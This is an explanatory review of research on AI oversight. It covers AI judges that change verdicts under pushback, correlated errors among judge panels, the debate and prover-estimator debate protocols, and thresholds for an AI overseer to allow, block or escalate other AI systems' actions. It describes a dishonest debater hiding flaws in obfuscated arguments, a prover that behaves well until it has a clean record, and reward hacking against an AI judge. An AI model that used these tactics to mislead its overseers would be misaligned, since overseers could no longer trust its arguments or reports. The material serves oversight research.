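*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that some patients' predictions depended on the random seed, even among medical models that performed equally well overall. The seed is an arbitrary number that sets the random choices made in training. The refitted heart attack models that Riley and Collins studied also gave the same person different predictions, but because each model was fitted to a different sample of patients.

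The problem may be smaller than worst-case calculations suggest. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which examines predictions of whether released prisoners will reoffend, points out that the number of equally good models matters less than how much their predictions overlap. A thousand models could work differently and still give the same prediction for nearly everyone.

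### Presenting an argument for the other side

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep a correct answer after reading an argument against it. They used 2,052 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They first had a model write an argument of one to ten sentences for a wrong option. In a new session, the model answered the question without the argument. If it was right, they showed it the argument and asked again.

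The *answer flip rate* is the share of a model's correct answers that it then abandoned. Unlike the flip probability, it describes the model's behaviour rather than uncertainty about the truth. Among seven models, it ranged from 17.5 percent for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, and GPT-5.1's was 23.4 percent. Longer arguments had little effect on average. Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the rate by an average of 7.1 percentage points.

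The average rate also varied by subject, from 20.9 percent for elementary mathematics to 80.8 percent for moral disputes. Elementary mathematics questions are rarely close, so those changes show that the models are unsteady. Some of the changes in moral disputes may occur because the questions have more than one defensible answer.

Nikeghbal and colleagues only challenged correct answers, but a good judge should abandon a wrong one. Suppose a judge gives the right yes-or-no verdict in a share a of cases. After a challenge, it abandons a share h of its right verdicts and a share g of its wrong ones. Its accuracy is then

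a(1 − h) + (1 − a)g.

Challenging a judge model's verdicts improves its accuracy only if g/h is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is its initial accuracy, g is the rate at which it abandons wrong verdicts, and h is the rate at which it abandons right ones. For example, a judge that starts with 80 percent accuracy improves only if it abandons wrong verdicts at more than four times the rate of right ones.

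AI models change their verdicts far more often under pushback than when the question changes in minor ways. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a paper from researchers at Meta, tested nine models on 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a message was toxic or whether AI had written a text. Repeating the question, adding random characters or swapping the order of arguments changed 2 to 9 percent of verdicts, depending on the model. Scripted pushback, such as a false claim that three reviewers disagreed, changed 25 to 71 percent. A second AI model that adapted its arguments over ten turns changed 62 to 91 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest model under the minor changes, at 2 percent, but changed 44 percent of its verdicts under sustained pressure.

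Under scripted pushback, 56 to 63 percent of the changed verdicts went from right to wrong, and with the adaptive persuader the share was 70 percent. Pushback therefore lowered accuracy overall. Right verdicts weren't necessarily easier to overturn, though. If a judge starts with 60 percent accuracy and is equally likely to abandon a right verdict or a wrong one, 60 percent of its changes will be from right to wrong.

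The Meta researchers deliberately chose borderline items. When they repeated one safety task with ordinary items, scripted pushback changed verdicts less often, by 5 to 13 percentage points, but the adaptive persuader still changed 70 percent of them. In that task, at least, the persuader's success did not depend on the questions being close.

### Agreement and confidence as signs of a close case

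When models disagree, the question is often one that people find hard too. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three doctoral students classify texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed more on texts that also divided the students. Clarifying one vague set of instructions increased agreement among people and between people and models, so some of these cases were close because the definition was unsettled, as with Florida's dented punch cards.

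Agreement among models is much weaker evidence that a question is easy. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with the formula

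k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the answer is 2.2. Even 100 judges with the same correlation would be worth only 2.5.

| Panel's verdict | Sentence pairs | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 319 | 9.1% |
| Divided | 681 | 36.9% |

Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be unanimous and wrong. An overseer who reviewed every divided verdict would find about 90 percent of the panel's errors, but would have to review 68 percent of the cases. The panel's disagreement correlated at only 0.30 with disagreement among people, so it identified contested questions rather poorly.

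Some shared errors arise because some questions are hard for everyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that estimates of excess agreement depend on how researchers account for difficulty. Kohli grouped the sentence pairs by how much people disagreed about them, and this disagreement explained only a small part of the correlation. But human disagreement may be a poor measure of how difficult a pair is for a model.

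Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimated that ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

Shared errors are a particular concern in matters of taste. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that when answers could be checked against facts, five AI judges agreed with people 88 percent as much as people agreed with one another. On two subjective measures, the figures were 58 and 66 percent.

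A model's stated confidence can be informative when it is low. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a model and human annotators judged which of two stories was more similar to a third and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. When the model rated its confidence 2 or 3, it agreed with people no more often than chance. But it gave a 5 in most cases, including some where people were unsure and agreed with it much less. Nikeghbal and colleagues similarly found that models hedged more in first answers they later abandoned.

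Models can express doubt more usefully if the overseer lets them decline to choose. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models that could answer "uncertain" did so on the same aspects of legal philosophy where people hesitated. In most disagreements between a model and a person, the model was uncertain and the person was not.

In *Jagged Judges*, the size of the majority among the nine models predicted which verdicts would change under pressure, with an average correlation of 0.59. Repeating the question and swapping the order were weaker predictors, at 0.42 and 0.37. A split among models is therefore a useful warning, but a case can still be close when the models are unanimous or highly confident.

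### How far the findings apply to newer models

None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026. Some of the findings come from fairly recent models, while others come only from older or smaller ones:

| Finding | Newest models tested |
|---|---|
| Pushback changes verdicts | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Models disagree more on texts that divide people | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 |
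| Some judges favour one position | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Arguments overturn correct answers | GPT-5.1, Qwen3.5-35B |
| A panel of nine judges is worth about two | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Rewording changes the decisions of fully repeatable committees | Qwen2.5-7B |

Newer models aren't always steadier. In *Jagged Judges*, GPT-5 kept an average of 42 percent of its verdicts across all the kinds of pressure, while GPT-5.2 kept 70 percent and GPT-5.4 kept 59 percent. The three steadiest models were also the only three that reasoned before answering. Grok-4.1 kept 65 percent of its verdicts without reasoning and 81 percent with it. Nikeghbal and colleagues switched reasoning off, so their rates may overstate the instability of models that normally reason.

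An overseer needs to test the same model, instructions and settings that are in use, and repeat the tests whenever any of them changes. Many of the test cases should lie near the decision threshold, because a model can look steady on easy ones. Even if none of 100 verdicts changes, the true rate of changed verdicts for similar cases could still be as high as 3 percent.

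## Arguments that depend on many uncertain steps

An AI model can judge every step of an argument fairly well and still misjudge the whole. Suppose an argument depends on 20 steps, all of which must be true. If the steps are independent and each is 99 percent likely to be true, the argument holds with a probability of 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent. If each step is 95 percent likely, the figure is only 36 percent. The argument is more likely to hold than to fail only if each step is at least 96.6 percent likely, so a judge who can't tell 96 percent from 97 can't tell whether the argument is more likely to hold or to fail.

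A failed argument doesn't make its conclusion false, since there may be other reasons to believe it. But a judge often has only one argument to evaluate, and something an AI system produces, such as a large computer program, can rest on thousands of claims.

### AI debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *AI debate* as a way for people to judge work that is too large for them to check. Two AI models argue about an answer in front of a human judge. One debater splits the answer into subclaims, and the other picks one to dispute. The first debater then splits that subclaim, and so on until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to check.

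*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The model traces the calculation, and the opponent disputes one step, a call to a library of shared code. In the end they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, which the judge can look up.

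With ten subclaims in each of six rounds, a full argument has a million final claims, but the judge checks only one. This saves a lot of work if the opponent can find the false subclaim in every round. The original proof that debate works assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power.

### Obfuscated arguments

A real debater may know that an argument contains a flaw but be unable to find it. Barnes and Christiano described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Debate update* (2020), after testing debates between people.

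The standard example concerns prime numbers. A computer can quickly tell whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor one that isn't. Suppose two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, run the quick test and learn that a number x is the product of two different large primes. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor.

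Exactly one of her ten claims is false, but Bob would have to factor x to know which. If he guesses, he has a 10 percent chance of picking the right interval, which Alice then divides into ten smaller ones. His chance of guessing right six rounds in a row is one in a million, and a number with hundreds of digits would take a hundred rounds or more. If he guesses wrong even once, the judge ends up checking a true claim.

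Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to be a problem, because Bob might persuade the judge that the quick test is much easier to verify than a search for factors. But they also described a way to defend any false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that is about 50 percent likely to be true. She argues that A is true and that A implies F. In formal logic, "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false, so exactly one of her two claims is false, and Bob doesn't know which.

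Alice can split each of those claims in the same way. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, one of which is false. Each claim is 99.9 percent likely to be true, but the argument is certainly wrong. Someone who multiplied the probabilities as if the claims were independent would give the argument a 37 percent chance of being right.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, such as one about a ball on a string. Honest arguments looked much the same. They showed two honest arguments that each had about 30 claims already, with less than half of the argument written out. The largest disagreement over the probability of a final claim was between roughly 100 percent and 96 percent. The judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater, and they thought this requirement was probably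 unreasonable.

They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw whenever the argument is wrong. That is possible if the argument is small, or if only many flaws could make it wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate, round by round

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice is the *prover*, who makes the argument. Bob is the *estimator*, who only says how likely each claim is. Before the first round, Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Each round then has six steps:

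1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims, which combine by an agreed rule, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true".
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. He can make one subclaim's probability depend on whether earlier ones are true.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities labels each subclaim true or false, and the agreed rule turns these labels into a result for the current claim.
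5. Alice gains the difference between this result and Bob's earlier probability if it lies in the direction she named, and loses it if it lies in the other direction. She scores zero if she said "about right". Bob's score is always the opposite of hers.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

In the last round, a human verdict on the remaining claim replaces the random draw. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so the human verdict counts most. Alice also earns a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. If Bob is honest, she can earn this reward reliably only by telling the truth.

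In the prime number example, Bob says there is no chance that x is prime. He gives each of Alice's ten intervals a 90 percent chance of containing no factor. His estimates are consistent because he treats the intervals as dependent, with exactly one containing a factor. Suppose Alice picks an interval at random and says that 90 percent is too low, and the judge can check that interval directly. Nine times out of ten she gains 0.1, and once in ten she loses 0.9, so her average gain is zero. She could do better only by working out where the factor is.

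Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't profitably challenge on average, using computation comparable to hers. However, their limit on his computation includes a factor of 4 for every subclaim in a round, which multiplies to about a million for 10 subclaims and a trillion for 20. The guarantee is therefore practical only if Alice uses few subclaims at a time.

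### The stability condition

An honest Alice faces a different difficulty, because Bob can spread a large error across many subclaims. Suppose her claim is true, but Bob gives it a probability of only 20 percent. In the next round, his subclaim probabilities must also make the claim 20 percent likely, or Alice will score from the inconsistency. If the claim needs all of 20 subclaims, he can give each one 96 percent and assume that no two are ever false together. Alice can pursue only one subclaim, so the error shrinks from 80 percentage points to 4. If that subclaim also needs 20 steps, Bob can reduce the error to 0.2 points.

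Alice therefore needs an argument in which small errors about the parts can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. In the July 2026 version of the theory, an argument is *ρ-stable* (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if it meets the following condition for every ε:

if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

This must hold for any combination of errors. A small ρ means the argument is stable. Bob's error can shrink by a factor of up to ρ in each round, so the stakes need to grow by the same factor to keep the penalty for his lie from shrinking.

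For an argument that needs every step, ρ is the number of steps. If each of 20 steps has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the argument has at most a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent and each has a 1 percent chance, the total is about 18 percent, close to that limit.

For a majority vote, ρ is the number of sources on the winning side divided by the number that would have to be wrong to end the majority. Suppose 40 of 60 published papers support a claim. The claim loses its majority if ten of the 40 are wrong, so ρ is 40/10, or 4. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-thirds majority like this as its example of a stable argument.

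In Florida in 2000, Bush's 537-vote lead would have disappeared if 269 of his roughly 2.9 million votes had really been for Gore. That makes ρ about 10,800, so an average of one error per 10,800 Bush ballots could have reversed the result.

| Argument | Errors that would overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 true reasons, any one of which is enough | All 20 | 1 |
| Majority vote, 60 of 60 sources agree | 30 of the 60 | 2 |
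| Majority vote, 40 of 60 sources agree | 10 of the 40 | 4 |
| Election won by 55 percent to 45 | 1 in 11 of the winner's votes | 11 |
| 20 steps, all needed | Any one | 20 |
| Majority vote, 50 of 99 sources agree | Any one of the 50 | 50 |
| Florida, 2000 | 269 of 2.9 million votes | About 10,800 |

An overseer can use these numbers without holding a debate. If an overseer misjudges a subclaim at most 2 percent of the time and will accept a 10 percent chance of being wrong about the conclusion, ρ can be at most 5. The two-thirds majority meets this requirement because the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most 8 percent, but the 20-step argument doesn't because the limit is 40 percent.

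The values of ρ multiply when subclaims rest on arguments of their own. If each of the 40 papers depends on a two-thirds majority of other papers, and each of those depends on a two-thirds majority of still others, the whole argument has a ρ of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that ρ is the same as a quantity that computer scientists had already studied, the *fractional block sensitivity*. A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims that would reverse the conclusion if all of them were reversed. Give each block B a weight w_B of zero or more, so that the weights of all the blocks containing any one subclaim add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that this rule allows:

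ρ = max Σ w_B.

To see why the two are equal, suppose a liar wants to make the conclusion wrong as often as possible while keeping each subclaim's chance of error at or below ε. The liar picks block B with probability ε·w_B and reverses every subclaim in it. Each subclaim is then wrong with probability at most ε, and the conclusion is wrong with probability ε times the total weight. The highest probability of a wrong conclusion that the liar can achieve is therefore ρε. In the 20-step argument, every step is a block with weight 1, so ρ is 20. The liar can divide 40 supporting papers into four blocks of ten, so ρ is 4.

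The earlier definition of stability contained a mistake. It required ρ to be less than 1, so that errors would shrink on the way to the conclusion. It also limited the error in each subclaim's probability *given the outcomes of the subclaims before it*. If those errors are all at most 1 percent, a majority of 60 agreeing sources will almost never fail.

But Bob can instead assign a 1 percent chance to all 60 sources being false together. Each source then has only a 1 percent chance of being wrong, but so does the conclusion, and ρ can't be less than 1. The old definition missed this lie because it counted only small errors, and once the first source is false, Bob's probability for the next is off by 100 percentage points. The new definition limits each subclaim's overall chance of error and allows for every way errors can coincide.

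ρ also measures how hard it is to find a flaw. If a conclusion is false, picking a subclaim at random with the right probabilities gives at least a 1 in ρ chance of finding a false one. Li and colleagues used this fact to design a simpler debate. Alice states which subclaims are true. Bob calculates ρ, and if it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that one until a human judge checks the last claim. If Alice says that 40 of 60 papers support a false claim, at least ten of the 40 don't, so Bob has at least a 25 percent chance of picking one that doesn't.

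Over three rounds with a ρ of 4, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1 in 64, and repeating the debate 191 times raises that chance to at least 95 percent. If each round has 60 subclaims, checking every final claim would take 216,000 human judgments.

Li and colleagues proved that no method that learns about the final claims only by asking for human judgments can do much better than ρ^d judgments for d rounds. In the three-round example, a method that is right 95 percent of the time needs at least 58 judgments. If every round has 20 subclaims and needs them all, the minimum is 7,200 judgments for 8,000 final claims, so debate saves very little work on arguments that need every step.

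The requirement also applies outside debate. *How to Avoid Debate* studies proofs by a single AI with no opponent, and in one of its two settings the conclusion must hold even if the human judge gives some wrong answers.

### Rejecting true arguments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability to prove that an honest Alice can win, but not to prove that Bob can defeat a dishonest Alice. If Alice gives a fragile argument, Bob can spread his doubt over the subclaims, as he did with the prime number, whether her answer is true or false. The protocol therefore rejects the argument in both cases, so instability makes it less useful but not less safe.

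"Safe" here means that Alice doesn't gain by lying. A refusal can still do harm, for example if Alice has a true but fragile argument that a bridge is about to collapse. The effect depends on what the overseer does next. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so Alice may still win some of them with a false answer. The newer protocol by Li and colleagues avoids this weakness, because Bob has the same minimum chance of catching a lie on every question.

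The guarantee for prover-estimator debate also assumes that Alice and Bob know about the same things. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about the first version, Irving accepted that a stronger or very different Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against. He also agreed that a systematic bias in human judgments could undermine the method. For instance, if people always find cheerful claims more believable, Alice can choose subclaims that exploit this.

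### Barnes's objection

In the same discussion, Barnes objected that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including every proof that depends on every step being correct. The new definition no longer excludes such arguments, but the work needed to check them grows with ρ^d.

Barnes argued that the new protocol should not change anyone's view of the obfuscated arguments problem much. A judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was accepting honest arguments, and the protocol still rejects many of them. Barnes would prefer a protocol that could detect whether the debaters would know where to look for a flaw if there were one. They would know where to look in a proof about prime numbers, because they understand the mathematics, but not in a list of intervals.

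Irving agreed with much of this and wanted more experiments with people, because later studies had been too small to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, thought the result was more important than Barnes did, and suggested measuring how often stable arguments exist. In one proposed test, two debaters who can see a textbook proof argue about whether it uses a certain theorem, in front of a judge who can't see it. Pfau admitted that it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in this test. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have found more stable arguments if they had looked for separate lines of evidence.

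For exact claims, such as theorems, formal proof is another answer to the objection, because it can make an error in any step so unlikely that fragility does no harm. The prover writes every step in a language such as Lean, and a program checks them all. If a proof has 100,000 steps and the checker has a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong about each, the chance that the proof is wrong is at most one in 10,000, even though ρ is 100,000.

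Events in 2026 support this answer. AI models have written machine-checked proofs that settle mathematical problems open for decades, and others that establish security properties of widely used software. Overseers can therefore now check long arguments in which every step must hold, if somebody can state those arguments exactly.

But formal proof doesn't answer Barnes's objection for other kinds of argument. A program can check the algebra in a physics problem, but not whether the equations describe a real iceberg. A company can prove that a program never reads the wrong part of a computer's memory and still not know whether releasing it is wise. Such questions depend on human judgments, each with perhaps a few percent chance of being wrong, and an argument that needs 20 of them to be right is still unreliable.

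### Shared errors

For claims that depend on human judgment, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend redundancy, which means supporting each step with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. If each source is wrong 10 percent of the time, a 20-step argument with one source per step has only a 12 percent chance of holding. With 11 independent sources per step, the majority is wrong 0.03 percent of the time, and the argument has a 99.4 percent chance of holding.

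Now suppose that each step has its own database, which is wrong 10 percent of the time, and that all 11 sources for the step copied it. The 11 sources are right or wrong together, so the chance that the whole argument is right falls back to 12 percent. A judge who checks single sources will find a 10 percent error rate whether or not the sources are independent, so these checks can't reveal the copying.

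A much weaker connection between sources also limits what redundancy can achieve. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a post about the earlier version of the protocol, applies the formula that Kohli used for panels of AI judges. As the number of sources grows, the number of independent sources they are worth approaches 1/r, where r is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.01, no number of sources is worth more than 100 independent ones:

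| Number of sources | Worth if r = 0.01 | Worth if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10 |

The formula's figure of a hundred independent sources describes how much the sources' average error varies, and a majority vote can fail far more often than that figure suggests. The post uses a standard inequality to find the worst case, though its author asked others to check the work. If each source is wrong 10 percent of the time and the correlation is 0.01, the majority can be wrong up to 0.56 percent of the time, however many sources there are. With 100 truly independent sources, it would be wrong less than one time in a trillion. Over 20 steps, the worst case adds up to an 11 percent chance of failure.

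The new definition of stability already allows for shared errors, so correlation doesn't raise ρ. A majority vote of 60 agreeing sources has a ρ of 2 whether or not the sources are independent. But that guarantees only that the conclusion is at most twice as likely to be wrong as a single source, or 20 percent in this example. Anyone who claims an error rate of 0.03 percent has to show that the sources are independent. If they aren't, a false conclusion can pass as well supported, so wrongly assuming independence in this case affects safety and not just usefulness.

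Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't check independence and that someone has to establish it another way. The post suggests estimating the correlation from past debates and refusing to rely on a majority vote when the worst-case estimate is too high. With only two sources, distinguishing a correlation of 0.01 from zero would take about 40,000 past cases. A dishonest prover could also behave well until it had a clean record. It may be more practical to ask where each source got its information and to count sources that share an origin as one.

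### An attempt to train the debaters

The theory describes what ideal debaters would do, and training may not produce such debaters. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play both roles in prover-estimator debate. The models debated whether a given answer to a reading test question was correct, where each passage in the test can run to several thousand words. Stronger AI models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the debates in place of a human.

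Their main experiment used a model with 1 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They updated the estimator after every batch of debates to make its probabilities more accurate, and the prover after every fifth batch to help it win more points. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, with no clear upward trend. The prover's reward remained mostly negative, and it behaved hardly differently from the untrained model. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also failed to improve steadily.

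In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent at every level, even though it could read the passage. Because the subclaims were unrelated, the judge's verdicts were also weak evidence of whether the original answer was right, so both models had little to learn from.

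Guan and Hou describe the failure as structural and not just a matter of scale. Their evidence for that is weak, because all three models were very small by 2026 standards, and they themselves list model size among the likely causes. The debates were also too short for the long chains of argument in which obfuscation arises, and the experiment included no test with deliberately hidden flaws. A prover must be able to write relevant subclaims before it can build an obfuscated argument. The results do show that good incentives aren't enough if the debaters are too weak to respond to them. Guan and Hou propose training the estimator on its own until its probabilities are reliable before letting it debate.

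Research with other models has been more encouraging. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate improved on consultancy, in which a single AI advises the judge, but only if the judge was capable enough. The pairs that benefited included Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash.

Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes models trained on mathematics problems with an AI judge. When a single model was trained to score well with the judge, its scores kept rising while its accuracy peaked early and then fell. Accuracy rose along with the scores when two models trained by debating each other. The researchers could see when the judge was wrong because the problems had known answers; without those answers, the rising scores would have looked like progress in both cases.

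## When an AI overseer should decide, abstain or escalate

An overseer that doubts its verdict can decide anyway, abstain or escalate. If it *abstains*, it gives no verdict and a default fixed in advance applies. If it *escalates*, it passes the case to a slower, more expensive or better-informed judge. The best choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, how much time and money a review takes, and how often the reviewer is wrong.

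### The review band

Suppose an AI overseer checks actions that other AI systems propose, such as deleting a file or sending a payment. Allowing a harmful action causes a loss of 100 units, blocking a harmless one causes a loss of 1, and asking a person to review the action causes a loss of 0.2. If p is the probability that the action is harmful, the expected loss is 100p for allowing it and 1 − p for blocking it. These are equal when p is 1/101, or about 1 percent. Without a reviewer, the overseer should allow actions below that threshold and block those above it.

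When a reviewer is available, the overseer should escalate if the expected loss from its best immediate verdict is greater than the loss from the review itself plus the expected loss from the reviewer's mistakes. A perfect reviewer makes no mistakes, so escalating to one always has a loss of 0.2. Allowing the action has a lower expected loss than that only if p is below 0.2 percent, and blocking it does only if p is above 80 percent. The overseer should therefore escalate every case in between to a perfect reviewer.

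Now suppose the reviewer is right 90 percent of the time, for harmful and harmless actions alike. Escalating then costs

0.2 + 0.1 · 100p + 0.1 · (1 − p) = 0.3 + 9.9p.

This is less than the cost of allowing the action when p is above 0.33 percent, and less than the cost of blocking it when p is below 6.4 percent. The table shows the expected costs for three actions:

| Chance of harm | Allow | Block | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who is right 90% of the time |
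|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 2% | 2.00 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 50.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 5.25 |

The overseer should allow the first action and escalate the second. It should escalate the third only to a perfect reviewer. The other reviewer would let through a tenth of the harmful actions, which would do far more damage than blocking a few harmless ones. Even if that reviewer called the third action harmless, the chance of harm would still be 10 percent, so the overseer should block it.

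More generally, let H be the loss from allowing a harmful action, B the loss from blocking a harmless one and R the cost of review. Let u be the share of harmful actions that the reviewer allows, and v the share of harmless ones that the reviewer blocks. The overseer should escalate when p is between

(R + vB) / ((1 − u)H + vB) and ((1 − v)B − R) / (uH + (1 − v)B).

These are Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds for ordering a medical test, with the reviewer as the test and blocking as the treatment. The band shrinks quickly as the reviewer gets worse, mostly from the top:

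| Reviewer's accuracy | Escalate if the chance of harm is between |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20% and 80% |
| 99% | 0.21% and 40% |
| 95% | 0.26% and 13% |
| 90% | 0.33% and 6.4% |
| 80% | 0.50% and 2.9% |
| 60% | Never escalate |

An overseer that escalates whenever its confidence is near 50 percent would send this reviewer the wrong cases. The reviewer's accuracy figure also has to come from cases like the ones the overseer escalates, since reviewers may do worse on those than on ordinary cases.

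### Chow's rule

The simplest version of this calculation is *Chow's rule*, which C. K. Chow published in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none, and declining to answer, which Chow called rejecting, carries a fixed penalty c. The system should reject a case when the probability that its best answer is wrong exceeds c. If c is 0.2, it should answer only when its best answer is at least 80 percent likely to be right.

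For a yes-or-no question, the system rejects a case when its probability is between 20 and 80 percent. The band for the perfect reviewer above has the same upper limit, but its lower limit is 0.2 percent because one error is 100 times as bad as the other. If c is 0.5 or more, the system should never reject, since the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the threshold as a ratio of costs. If a right answer costs w_c, a wrong one w_e and a rejection w_r, the system should reject when the chance of error exceeds

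(w_r − w_c) / (w_e − w_c).

The rule also works when some mistakes are worse than others. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states that the system should reject whenever the expected loss from its answer is at least c.

Chow's rule assumes that the system knows the true probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only needs to know which side of each threshold the probability is on. If it should answer "yes" above 80 percent, it makes no difference whether the probability is 88 or 96 percent. But errors near a threshold can change the decision, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best results when the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer.

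The most important threshold for the overseer in the example is a very low probability, which is hard to estimate. If the overseer reports a 0.1 percent chance of harm for a group of actions when the true figure is 1 percent, it will allow them all. The average loss will be 1 unit per action, compared with 0.2 under perfect review. A tester would need about 900 similar actions, none of them harmful, to show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate of harm is below 0.33 percent.

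### Selective prediction

Researchers often don't know the costs, so they measure the trade-off between how many cases a model answers and how often it is wrong. In *selective prediction*, a model answers only when its confidence is above a chosen threshold. Its *coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and its *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold usually lowers both. For Kohli's panel of nine AI judges, accepting only unanimous verdicts would reduce coverage from 100 to 32 percent and the error rate from 28 to 9 percent.

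Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to choose the threshold so that an AI judge agrees with people as often as the user requires. The judge compares two texts, such as two summaries of the same post, and says which is better. For a target of 90 percent agreement, the method works as follows:

1. People compare 500 pairs of texts. The AI judge compares the same pairs and gives a confidence for each verdict.
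2. The researchers start with a very high threshold, such as 99.9 percent confidence, and count how often the judge disagrees with the majority of people on the pairs above it.
3. From that count, they calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, allowing for chance.
4. They lower the threshold in steps for as long as the upper limit stays at or below 10 percent.

The third step makes the method stricter than it may look. If the judge is wrong about 12 of the 200 pairs above the threshold, the observed error rate is 6 percent and the upper limit is about 9 percent, which is acceptable. With 15 mistakes, the observed rate is only 7.5 percent, but the upper limit is above 10 percent, which is too high.

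Jung and colleagues also arranged three models in a cascade. The cheapest, Mistral-7B, judged each pair first. If its confidence was too low, the pair went to GPT-3.5 Turbo and then to GPT-4 Turbo. If that model was also unsure, the pair got no verdict. They repeated the test 1,000 times with different random splits of the data:

| Method | Pairs with a verdict | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
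|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo judges every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, accepting confidence of 90% or more | 90% | 42% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with a threshold that ignores chance | 58% | 48% |
| Cascade with the full method | 56% | 91% |

The full method reached its target far more reliably than the third method, with almost the same coverage. The two cheaper models gave more than half of the full method's verdicts. In a test on chatbot conversations with a target of 80 percent, the cascade covered 79 percent of the pairs, and the cheaper models judged 88 percent of those.

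The reliability of a model's confidence figure depends on how it is obtained. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4 Turbo how confident it was, a right verdict had a higher confidence than a wrong one only 55 percent of the time, where chance would be 50 percent. Showing the model examples of five people's past choices, one person at a time, and averaging its answers raised that figure to 72 percent and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 22 percentage points to under 10.

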